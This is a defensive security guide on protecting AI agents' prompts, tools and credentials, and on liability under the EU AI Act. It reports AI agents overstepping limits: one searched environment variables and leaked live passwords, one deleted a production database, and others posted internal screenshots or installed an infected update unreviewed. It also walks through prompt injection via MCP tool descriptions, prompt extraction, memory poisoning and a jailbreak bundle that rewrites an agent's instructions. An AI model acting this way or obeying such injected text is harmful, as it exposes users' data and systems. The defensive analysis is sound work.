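None of these defences is reliable enough to protect a password, so the firm should write its prompt assuming that customers and competitors will read it, as its host and reseller already can. Deep and colleagues likewise advise moving sensitive operations into separate software that the model calls, because nobody can extract a credential from a model that never received it.

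Access decisions don't belong in the prompt either, even if they aren't secret. A later message can override a line telling the model to show handlers only their own insurer's claims. If the claims database checks the handler's login and returns only claims from that handler's insurer, the model can't disclose any others, even if someone persuades it to try.

The claims firm might go through an old prompt line by line:

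| Line in the old prompt | Where it should go |
|---|---|
| The key to the repair-price service | The settings of the program that looks up prices |
| "Show handlers only their own insurer's claims" | The database query, using the handler's login |
| "Payments over $5,000 need a manager's approval" | The payment software, which refuses them without approval |
| The list of garages under investigation | A separate check whose result goes only to the fraud team |
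| Tone, structure and standard wording of letters | The prompt |

Moving a secret like the garage list isn't always enough. If the check returned its result to the model, a handler could find out which garages are on the list by submitting claims and watching what happens, so the result has to bypass the conversation.

With these lines gone, a leak would give a competitor about ten days' worth of work on letter style. That risk justifies a confidentiality line and a simple output filter, but not a substitute prompt that makes the letters worse.

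### Trade-secret claims over prompts

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, is normally a proper means.

In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access the tool and prompting it to reveal its system prompt. Pathway replied that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health in June 2025.

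All three suits ended without a final judgment. OpenEvidence dropped the first, against Pathway, after Doximity bought the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It then settled with Veracity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It settled with Doximity in October 2026, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

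The suits therefore did not settle whether details that a model freely reveals can still be a trade secret, a question the law firm Troutman (2025) raised about them. Gershenson and Pope (2026) note in *Trade Secrets 2026* that early litigants compare prompts to source code, which a company can keep as a trade secret even after selling the compiled program. The comparison is imperfect because recovering source code from a compiled program takes skill, whereas some models reveal their prompts on request. A company has a better case if the other side gained access by lying or using stolen credentials.

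The claims firm shouldn't count on trade-secret law, but it can improve its legal position at little expense. Its contracts can forbid insurers from extracting the prompt. If an insurer did so anyway, the firm would have a claim for breach of contract even if the prompt isn't a trade secret. The confidentiality line and the output filter would also help show that the firm took reasonable steps to keep the prompt secret.

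### McKinsey's Lilli: 95 prompts in a database

Reading a well-written prompt does limited damage, but changing it can alter every answer a product gives. In early 2026, the security start-up CodeWall reported that it could have made such a change at the consulting firm McKinsey.

Lilli is McKinsey's internal AI platform, which its consultants use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 43,000 employees have access and send over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent with no login to attack Lilli. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests), 22 of which required no authentication.

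One of those endpoints saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into the database command. An attacker could put part of a command where a field name belonged, and the database would run it. This is SQL injection, a flaw known since the 1990s. Scanners tend to miss this variant because they test the values in a request rather than the field names. CodeWall says its agent used the database's error messages to refine its input 15 times, until it received live data.

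According to CodeWall, its agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts as accessible. It also reports finding 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including system prompts, which it says were in the same database. It says an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command, changing the advice consultants received or removing the limits on what Lilli would disclose. CodeWall doesn't say that its agent changed any of the prompts.

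CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March, and by its account McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. In a statement on 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention the prompts or whether anyone could have changed them.

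The flaw is well established, but how far it extended is unclear. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots, hashes or working demonstration. Its totals might be records the agent retrieved or just row counts. He also doubts that 15 attempts in two hours were enough to establish full read and write access.

The claim about the prompts depends on two technical details that CodeWall didn't publish. A flaw in the command that saves searches lets an attacker change another table only if the application's database account has permission to change it, and usually only if the database accepts an extra command in the same request. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey proofread and amended the post before the two agreed on a publication date. This makes outright invention unlikely, but it isn't confirmation from McKinsey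 that the prompts could be changed. CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so it had an interest in a dramatic account.

Kiledjian disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because a database with audit logging would record the change. But he agrees with the main warning and recommends version histories, monitoring and integrity controls for prompts. An integrator has reason to follow this advice even if the agent at McKinsey had only read access, because a web application often stores its settings and its customers' data in one database and uses one account for both.

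### The unauthorised change to Grok

Someone inside a company can change a system prompt without exploiting a software flaw. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone edited the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over within hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

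In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated its internal policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. The company restored the earlier version and said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

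The company never explained how the person had such access or why nobody there noticed sooner, according to heise. It was the second such incident in three months. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change on a former OpenAI employee, The Decoder reports. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* says that change led the chatbot to briefly censor some sources.

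Publishing a prompt lets outsiders examine each new version, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is running the published text. Users noticed the May change quickly because it produced strange answers to ordinary questions, but a line telling the claims assistant to trust one garage's invoices would produce normal letters, so users would have no reason to complain.

### Controls on changes

**Version control.** The firm keeps the prompt as a file in its code repository, which records each version with its author and date. Engineers can see which words changed and restore an earlier version within minutes. Edits made through an administration page or directly in a database bypass this record, so the firm has to block them.

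The repository should block any change to the prompt until someone other than its author has approved it. Many repositories let administrators override such a rule by default, so the firm should apply it to them too and send an alert if anyone turns it off. For most changes, a claims specialist is a better reviewer than another engineer, because a specialist will question an instruction to treat a garage's invoices as verified. Restoring a previously approved version needn't wait for approval, so staff can quickly undo a bad change that goes live at night.

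**The running application should have no write access to its prompt.** The release job packages the approved prompt with the application as a read-only file. If the prompt has to be in a database, the application's account should be able to read that table but not change it. An injection flaw like Lilli's might still expose the prompt, but the attacker couldn't use the application's account to rewrite it.

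The release job signs the hash of the approved prompt, as it does for the adapter. Before each request, the application hashes the prompt it is about to send and compares the result with the approved hash. This takes far less than a millisecond for a few pages of text. If the hashes differ, the application stops and alerts an engineer.

Most prompts have gaps for values that the application fills in, such as the date or the insurer's name, so the firm has to hash the template before the application adds them. An attacker who can edit the customer table could then add a sentence to an insurer's name, and that sentence would enter the prompt even though the template's hash still matched. The application should therefore check the values separately and accept only insurer names from a fixed list.

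The hash check can't detect a change that the host or reseller makes after the request leaves the firm, or a harmful line that a reviewer has approved. An attacker who controls the application can also turn the check off.

**Fixed test questions.** Every morning, the firm sends the same 40 invented claims through the live service and compares each decision, such as pay, refer or reject, with the approved one. It doesn't compare the wording of letters, which varies even when nothing has changed. If a change alters 5% of decisions, the chance that at least one of the 40 claims reveals it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If a change alters 1%, the chance is only 33%.

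The test questions will probably miss a line about one garage, but the hash check would catch it if someone added it to the stored prompt. The test questions can catch broader changes made anywhere along the route, including at the host or reseller. Since a model's answers sometimes vary even when the prompt hasn't changed, the firm should repeat a failed question a few times before raising the alarm.

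Together these controls shorten the time before someone notices a silent change to the prompt. The firm estimated a $90,000 loss by assuming the change would go unnoticed for 20 working days. If the hash check or the test questions reveal it within one working day, the loss falls to 6 × $1,500 × 1 × 0.5 = $4,500.

### A change record

Most of the record comes from the repository and the release job automatically. At the claims firm, an entry might look like this:

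| Entry | Prompt change 15 |
|---|---|
| Text added | "If a repair invoice has no tax number, ask the handler for it before drafting the letter." |
| Text removed | None |
| Reason | Two insurers returned letters that relied on incomplete invoices |
| Written by | A developer, 12 November 2026 |
| Approved by | A claims specialist, 13 November 2026 |
| Hash, old and new | 7c1e90ab… and e42d5f07… |
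| Model version tested | The frontier model's exact version name |
| Test result | 38 of 40 decisions unchanged; 2 now ask for a tax number, as intended |
| Released | 13 November, 14:10; both servers report the new hash |
| Version to restore if it fails | 14 |

The exact text matters more than a description, because an author hiding a harmful line would describe the change as a correction to the wording. The model version is included because an update from the model's developer can change the answers while the prompt stays the same. Without the version, an engineer might spend a day looking for an intruder. After an approved change, the two new answers become the expected ones for the morning test.

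The firm should protect the test claims and their expected answers as carefully as the prompt, with the same approval rule, because someone who could edit both the prompt and the expected answers could make a harmful change pass the test. The files that instruct the firm's agent need these controls too, though they are harder to protect if the agent can write to them.

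## Secure an agent's instructions, tools and credentials

The claims firm ranked its agent configuration above everything else it holds because the credentials in it open claim files and a changed setting could let false payments through. The controls for system prompts cover only part of the configuration, which also contains tools that other companies wrote, keys to other systems and notes that the agent writes itself.

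### The parts of an agent configuration

An agent's instruction files contain text that its software adds to the system prompt. Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, usually have one file for all their work and another in each project. A tool connection specifies where a tool runs and how the agent's software calls it. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens for one kind of task. Permissions set which tools the agent may use and which calls need a person's approval. Memory stores notes from earlier conversations, and credentials are the keys and passwords the tools use to access other systems.

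| Part | What someone gains by reading it | What someone gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | The firm's working rules, which help a fraudster word a claim | An order the agent follows in every later job |
| Tool connections | A map of the firm's internal systems | Claim data, by sending calls to their own server |
| Skills | The firm's procedures and scripts | Code that runs with the agent's rights |
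| Permissions | A list of the actions nobody checks | The removal of a check, such as approval for payments |
| Memory | Private details from earlier conversations | False facts or instructions that remain after the intruder has gone |
| Stored credentials | Direct access to email, claims and payments, without the agent | The firm's prompts, if the agent starts using a key to an account the intruder can monitor |

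A single mistake can reveal several parts of an agent's configuration at once. The security consultancy SRLabs describes an AI application whose server showed a debugging page to anyone who sent it a faulty request. The page contained an administrator's password, the system prompt and a list of every internal address the server answered.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. An agent that supports it can use any tool whose maker provides an MCP server, which is a program that offers the tool in a standard form. A call works like this:

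1. The agent's software connects to the server, which may run on the same computer or at another company.
2. The server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in plain language.
3. The software adds this list to the text the model reads.
4. When the model wants to use a tool, it writes the tool's name and the inputs, and the software passes them to the server.
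5. The server does the work and sends back a result, which the software also adds to the model's text.

The server's text therefore reaches the model both in the tool's description and in its results. A model can't reliably distinguish this text from its real instructions, so whoever controls the server can try to direct the agent. This attack, called prompt injection, also works through documents, emails and web pages that an agent reads. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten main risks for agents, according to Bharat Threat Feed's *AI Threat Watch* (2026).

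Suppose the claims firm gets repair prices from another company's MCP server. Someone who breaks into that company adds an instruction to the tool's description to include the claimant's name and policy number in every query. The agent may then send these details and still get correct prices back.

A tool server that passes review before an agent connects to it can still become harmful, because its owner can change it later. The security company Zenity demonstrated this with a server that turned harmful in a new version. The new version used the tool's description to make an agent send a company's new sales leads to outside storage, and used the tool's responses to make the agent encrypt the leads in the company's own customer database. It could also alter the agent's memory.

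An MCP server or other add-on that runs on the firm's own machines is an ordinary program, with whatever access the machine allows. Codenotary mentions malicious or vulnerable agent extensions that, once a user installed them, had full access to files and the network and could send out credentials.

### An add-on that inserted advertising

An add-on can do harm with text alone. *Prompt Adware*, published by the security company Check Point in November 2026, describes a free bundle called Haiou that tries to bypass the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, partly by presenting security requests as a hacking contest. Haiou also installs skills for breaking into systems and reverse-engineering software.

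Haiou's users presumably wanted those features, but they may not have expected it to rewrite Codex's global instructions so that a greeting such as "hello" triggers an advertisement for a gateway that sells access to language models. The bundle had 403 stars and 77 copies on GitHub by early November, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). These figures don't count installations, which could be higher because another configuration tool, Codex-X, includes Haiou.

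The harm so far is small. Check Point's researcher Drimel (2026) writes in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that the firm did not see Haiou steal company data and has no evidence that the advertised gateway is malicious. The bundle's developer had also experimented with Anthropic's Claude Code, which detected the injected instruction in Check Point's test and did not follow it. That is encouraging, but one refusal is weak evidence that Claude Code would also refuse differently worded instructions.

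Drimel is more concerned that the same method could quietly steer an agent's recommendations or technical advice. At the claims firm, a skill copied from a public site could make the agent slightly favor one garage.

### Projects and packages that attack coding agents

A coding agent can load harmful settings when its user opens a project. In 2025 Check Point found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, started MCP servers named in a project's folder without warning (Techzine, *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*). Someone who could add files to a shared project could therefore run code on the computers of colleagues who used Codex in it. OpenAI fixed the flaw 13 days after Check Point reported it.

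Criminals used a similar weakness in June 2026, in an attack known as Miasma or Hades. They put malicious code into one of Microsoft's public projects and into 37 files for about 19 packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to Bharat Threat Feed, the code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code, because these programs applied settings in the project's folders. The code collected cloud keys, code-hosting credentials and the AI assistants' own configuration files. 73 projects in Microsoft's GitHub organisations were later disabled.

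An agent can also install the malicious package itself. On 24 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a package that many companies use to connect to language models. SentinelOne (2026) reports that one coding agent, allowed to act without asking its user, updated to an infected version before anyone reviewed the update. SentinelOne also says its own software blocked the malicious code. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the agent's unreviewed update shows the risk however well the software works.

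A package that runs once can leave instructions for an agent to follow later. In *NVIDIA Red Team Exposes AI Coding Agent Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex*, Pinkston (2026) reports that NVIDIA's researchers showed an infected package could rewrite a project's instruction file during a software build. The agent then added backdoors to the code and hid them from human reviewers.

This matters to the claims firm because its engineers build the assistant with coding agents. A coding agent has access to its user's files and credentials, as Docker points out in its account of an earlier package attack, on the build tool Nx in August 2025. Someone who takes over an engineer's coding agent may be able to edit the assistant's configuration without attacking the assistant itself.

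### Keys left in settings files

Companies also publish agents' credentials by accident. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, but if the user chooses "don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file in the project. As toolpotion (2026) explains in *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo？*, the rule may contain the entire command, including any password in it.

Claude Code sets the version-control software on that computer to ignore the file, but this doesn't protect copies on other computers or a file that someone had already added to the project. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file in public repositories, and 1,122 of them contained at least one secret. More than a third of those gave direct access to a database. Apiiro ran Gitleaks, a common secret scanner, on the 1,122 files, and it flagged only 564, about half.

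Apiiro also found secrets in places including earlier versions of files, shared settings and saved transcripts of agents' chats, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) reports a total of 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 repositories. About 1% of the settings files had a problem, so most users were unaffected, but a company with 20 engineers and 200 repositories could easily have a file with a problem.

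Developers write keys into instruction files too. Radware's *The New .env* found Google and Gemini keys most often, and also found database passwords and payment-service keys. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a check of the usual places would have missed it.

Agents may also go looking for secrets. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding agent, unable to find its settings file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live production passwords. It also leaked tokens for an HR system and repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. An ordinary program would usually have stopped with an error message, but the agent found another way to continue. Warnings from earlier sessions didn't stop it from doing this again.

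An agent that can read internal systems and write to a public site can leak more than passwords, even without an attacker. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) describes how coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations, including billing records, to public GitHub repositories.

### Default roles that covered every agent

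A cloud agent has a service identity, and the role attached to that identity lists what the agent may do. On Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, the default role was much too broad. Zenity's researchers published this flaw in October 2026 under the name AgentCorruption.

They built a simple agent and asked it in chat for the temporary credentials that its machine held, and the agent sent them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AgentCorruption* that the credentials also worked outside the platform. The default role wasn't tailored to the one agent. It applied to all AgentCore agents in the same account and region, and allowed its holder to:

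- download other agents' software, including source code
- call internal agents that were never meant to be public
- read users' private conversations
- change other agents' memories
- fetch stored keys to outside services

Zenity Labs' *Security Research* adds that its team could delete conversations or take them over by changing the chat history. The memory access is perhaps the most worrying. Zenity planted notes directing other agents to fetch fresh instructions from an outside address before every answer. These notes stay until someone finds them, whereas the stolen credentials expire within hours.

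Zenity reported the exposed credentials in December 2025 and the broad role in January 2026. Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain in February. The role was unchanged on 22 June, but by 29 September Amazon had narrowed it, so an agent could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or open the main store of secrets.

Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". That fairly describes how roles work, since customers could always attach a narrower one. But a small firm is likely to keep the default, and Amazon later cut the default's permissions, which suggests it allowed more than agents needed. Zenity has a commercial interest in reporting such problems because it sells security for agents, but Unit 42 separately found that a compromised AgentCore agent could download the software of other agents across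 an account.

A firm that set up its agents before the change should check their roles, because a new default doesn't necessarily alter existing ones. A narrow role is also the best protection against flaws nobody has found yet. In September, BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs reported two flaws in AgentCore's software kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and get its cloud credentials, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*. An attacker needed little more than a package name, according to Smith (2026) in *A Package Name Was All It Took*.

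Google's Vertex AI had a similar default. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an agent whose default identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Its credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software images. The researchers obtained the credentials by deploying the agent with a tool they had written to expose them, so their test resembles installing a stranger's agent more than chatting with a legitimate one.

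Under Vertex AI's default settings, an agent's credentials could in principle be used to reach Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Unit 42 didn't access any of them, because an agent also needs a separate permission that Google does not grant by default. Google changed its documentation after the report and recommends that customers replace the default identity with one of their own.

### One identity and a narrow role for each agent

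An integrator can follow Google's advice on any platform by giving each agent its own identity and few rights, as it would any other program. If the claims firm later adds an agent to answer billing questions, that agent shouldn't share the claims agent's account. With separate accounts, the firm can tell from the logs which agent did what, and can switch one off without stopping the other.

Amazon is making this easier. In December 2026 it previewed a service that gives each agent its own identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Greenlight, announced with it, uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, as EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reports. Automated reasoning can in principle prove that a set of rules never lets an agent open another insurer's files, but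 it can't show whether a payment the rules allow is honest.

When the claims firm's engineers first built the agent, they gave it one broad account for all nine tools, because they wanted it to work. The table shows what each tool could do then and what it needs:

| Tool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search policies | Read every insurer's policies | Read the policies of the handler's insurer |
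| Open a claim file | Open any of 50,000 files | Open the one claim the handler is working on |
| Read uploaded documents | Read the whole document store | Read the documents attached to that claim |
| Look up repair prices | Send any text to the price service | Send only a car model and a part number |
| Check earlier claims | Read any person's full history | Get the dates and types of this claimant's earlier claims |
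| Draft a letter | Create or overwrite any document | Add a new draft to that claim |
| Send an email | Write to any address, with any attachment | Write to addresses already on the claim, after the handler clicks "send" |
| Book an assessor's visit | Read and edit every assessor's calendar | See free times and book one visit for that claim |
| Enter a payment | Pay anyone any amount; the agent's settings control approval | Propose a payment to a payee the insurer has verified; the payment software requires approval |

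Handlers lose very little by these cuts, because they don't need the agent to open claims they aren't working on. The limit on price queries is easy to overlook, but a search box that accepts any text can also be used to send information out, so the firm's software should build the query from fixed fields.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a useful check on the result. According to Bharat Threat Feed, the rule allows an agent no more than two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted input, and the ability to act on the outside world without human approval. The old claims agent had all three, since it could open a claim file, read an invoice from a stranger and send an email. Under the new rules, a handler approves each email and each payment.

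The rule is a rough guide, and approved actions can still go wrong. To reduce the risk further, the firm could have a separate model read the uploaded documents. This model would have no tools and could return only a date, an amount, a tax number and a garage chosen from a fixed list. An instruction hidden in an invoice then could not reach the agent that handles payments, although a false amount still could.

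### Supplying credentials at run time

A narrow role helps less if the agent holds a permanent password that anyone can copy. The firm can keep passwords away from both the model and the machine that runs the agent's software:

1. A handler signs in and opens a claim.
2. The application asks a credential service for a token, a temporary pass that names the agent, the handler and the claim. It expires after 15 minutes.
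3. The model writes a tool call, which contains no credentials.
4. A gateway on another machine compares the call with the token and with the rules for that tool.
5. If the rules allow the call, the gateway adds the real password or key, makes the call and returns only the result.

A stolen token gives access to one claim for 15 minutes. The gateway can also hold the reseller's key, which makes the key harder to steal for LLMjacking. As the AgentCore case shows, the agent's machine may also have its own cloud identity, which should be able to reach only the gateway.

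Under this arrangement, environment variables contain no passwords for an agent to find. The firm should also make its software stop and alert an engineer when a settings file is missing, so the agent can't look for a substitute.

With this change, an instruction hidden in an uploaded document can expose only one claim, a loss of about $20 at the firm's rate, compared with the $1,000,000 the firm estimated was at risk with the old credentials. An intruder who takes over the agent's software can collect files as handlers open them. At 600 claims a day, the loss would be $12,000 in one day and $240,000 in 20 working days, assuming no claim comes up twice. The gateway won't detect these reads because they look like normal work, so the firm still needs to monitor the machine itself.

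The loss from false payments also falls. The firm assumed that an attacker could switch off human approval when it estimated a loss of $360,000, but that is no longer possible once the payment software enforces approval. If approvers catch half the false payments, the loss is $180,000. It falls to 6 × $3,000 × 1 × 0.5 = $9,000 if someone also compares each day's payments with the original invoices.

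The gateway becomes the most valuable target because it holds all the real credentials. It should be a small, single-purpose program that only two or three people can change. A firm that can't maintain one is better off with a commercial secrets service than with code it writes itself.

Keeping test and production apart also limits the damage from an agent's mistakes. On 25 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent in Cursor took nine seconds to delete the entire production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Zenity reports that a single command to the hosting company also removed the backups stored at the same level. Aembit, which sells access control for software, advises that credentials for one environment should never work in another. Backups should be kept in an account that no agent can access.

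### Pinning and reviewing tools and skills

The claims firm should pin the tools that run on its own machines, as it pins its models, and turn off automatic updates. Waiting about a week before installing a new version also helps. In a spring 2026 attack on Axios, a widely used web package, the first infection came 89 seconds after the malicious version appeared, according to SentinelOne. SentinelOne says it detected the Axios and LiteLLM attacks on the day they began, so a firm that waited would probably have heard about both in time. But waiting also delays security fixes, so someone has to approve urgent ones by hand.

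The firm can't pin a tool that runs at another company, but it can record a hash of the tool's name, description and inputs, and have the gateway refuse the tool if any of these changes. This would catch the added line about policy numbers, but not a server that keeps its description and starts returning harmful results. The firm therefore still needs strict limits on what the agent sends and does.

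An engineer reads a skill's whole folder and saves a copy in the firm's repository, and the agent loads only that copy. Reviewers should look for instructions unrelated to the task, web addresses, and commands that change other instruction files. Haiou would have failed at least the last check. A claims specialist can often write a one-page skill faster than an engineer can check a stranger's.

Coding agents should also never load a project's agent settings automatically. Engineers can open an unfamiliar project on a virtual machine that holds no credentials, read its agent files there, and then decide whether to trust them. SecurityBuzz's *The Codex Trap* recommends requiring an owner's approval for changes to these files and watching for unexpected MCP servers. The secret scanner needs a custom rule for saved commands, because Gitleaks missed many that contained secrets.

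### Approvals, memory and logs

The rest of the agent's configuration, except its memory, should go through the same approval process as the system prompt, and the running application should likewise be unable to rewrite it. A package might still alter an instruction file during the build, so the release job should compare every instruction file with its approved version just before release.

Approving individual actions is harder because people stop paying attention. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks the practice fails when repeated, and quotes the remark that "humans are not terribly consistent". *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) raises a similar concern about companies with thousands of agents.

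At the claims firm, for example, if each of 600 claims takes eight tool calls, approving every call means 4,800 decisions a day, or more than 13 hours of work at ten seconds each, and nobody would read them properly. If only emails and payments need approval, each handler makes one or two decisions about a claim they already know. The approval screen should show the payee, the amount and the original invoice rather than the agent's summary, because an injected instruction could have influenced the summary.

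Memory is the one part that an agent has to write to. The safest choice is to have none, and the claims agent hardly needs it, because the claim file already records what happened. If handlers want the agent to remember preferences, such as the length of a letter, the firm can store these as fixed settings. If the agent must keep free-text notes, each should belong to one claim, show which conversation or document it came from and expire when the claim closes. A poisoned note could then affect only that claim.

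The gateway should write the logs, because an agent that can edit its own logs can remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The gateway sends each entry to storage in a separate cloud account, where the agent's identity has no rights. Each entry contains the time, agent, handler, claim number, tool, inputs, the gateway's decision and the hash of the configuration in use. It leaves out passwords and the contents of claim files, so the log doesn't become another store of private data.

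Refused calls are the most useful log entries. A well-built agent seldom requests another insurer's claim or a payment to an unknown payee, so even one such request is worth investigating. It may be a programming error or the first sign that someone has hidden instructions in a document.

An engineer can test these controls without involving the model. For each of the nine tools, the engineer writes one call that the rules forbid, such as opening a second claim or paying a new account, and sends it straight to the gateway. All nine calls should fail and appear in the log. Unlike a test of the model's behaviour, this test's result doesn't vary between runs, so the release job can run it after every change.

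## Agree who is responsible and what happens after a breach

If someone copies the claims firm's adapter from its host, the insurers will turn to the claims firm, because they have no contract with the host. The firm can demand from the host only what the law or the contract between them provides, so it needs to settle with the host, before any breach, who does what.

### Who owes what to whom

| Company | What it should owe | To whom |
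|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Information about the model's abilities and limits; notice before it changes or withdraws a hosted model | Integrators; resellers |
| Host | The agreed model and adapter, unaltered; secrecy; prompt notice of a breach; deletion on request | The integrator or reseller that signed the contract |
| Reseller | Requests passed unchanged to agreed hosts; breach notices forwarded without delay | Integrator |
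| Integrator | A product that works as promised; protection for claim data; compliance with the developer's terms | Insurers; reseller or upstream developer |
| Insurer | Control of its staff's logins; real checks on payments; use of the product only for its stated purpose | Integrator; claimants; regulators |

Most of these duties exist only if a contract creates them, and a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it. If a router's host leaks the firm's prompts, the firm will usually have to claim against the router. The open model's developer probably owes the firm nothing for a fault in the model, because open licences disclaim almost all liability.

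The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties for personal data. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from processors, which handle it on the controller's behalf. When the assistant drafts a letter, the insurer is normally the controller, and the claims firm and its host are processors. But if the claims firm used the 40,000 letters to improve its own product, it probably became a controller for that use. The firm itself would then have to report a theft of the letters to the regulator.

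### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that uses a system in its work is a deployer. If the claims firm sells its assistant to insurers in the EU, the firm is the assistant's provider and the insurers are deployers. The upstream developer is the provider of the open model inside the assistant.

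According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, fine-tuning makes the firm the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Suppose the developer trained the open model on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. The firm's own training run took 2.9 × 10¹⁸, about 80,000 times less. The chip took four hours to finish that run and would need 38 years to reach the threshold.

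An integrator may not know or be able to estimate how much computing the original model took. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. The lower figure is more than 11,000 times the claims firm's computing.

The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model. An integrator that ruins a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a few examples doesn't become a model provider under the rule, though it remains responsible for the system it sells.

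Even above the threshold, the Commission would require documentation of only the changes and the new training data. Its guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The upstream developer must give integrators documentation about its model's abilities and limits. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. When an integrator builds the model into a product, the developer keeps its duties unless the developer explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The claims firm should check the licence for such an exclusion, because it could shift the model duties to the firm.

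### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude systems used solely for claims management. However, a system with a broad stated purpose counts as high-risk if any part of that purpose is high-risk. Regulators will look at advertising as well as technical documents, so a careless line in the claims firm's brochure could make its system high-risk.

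A customer could also change who is responsible. If a health insurer started using the claims assistant to set premiums, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the AI Act (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The claims firm would then have to supply technical documentation, describe known faults and give the insurer access for testing. The firm avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so it should state this in the contract and the instructions for use.

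Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act doesn't prescribe particular controls. The article clearly covers tampering with an adapter or prompt. It probably also covers theft that leaves the model unchanged, because it mentions attacks on confidentiality.

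If a breach means a high-risk system no longer meets the rules, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Each must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

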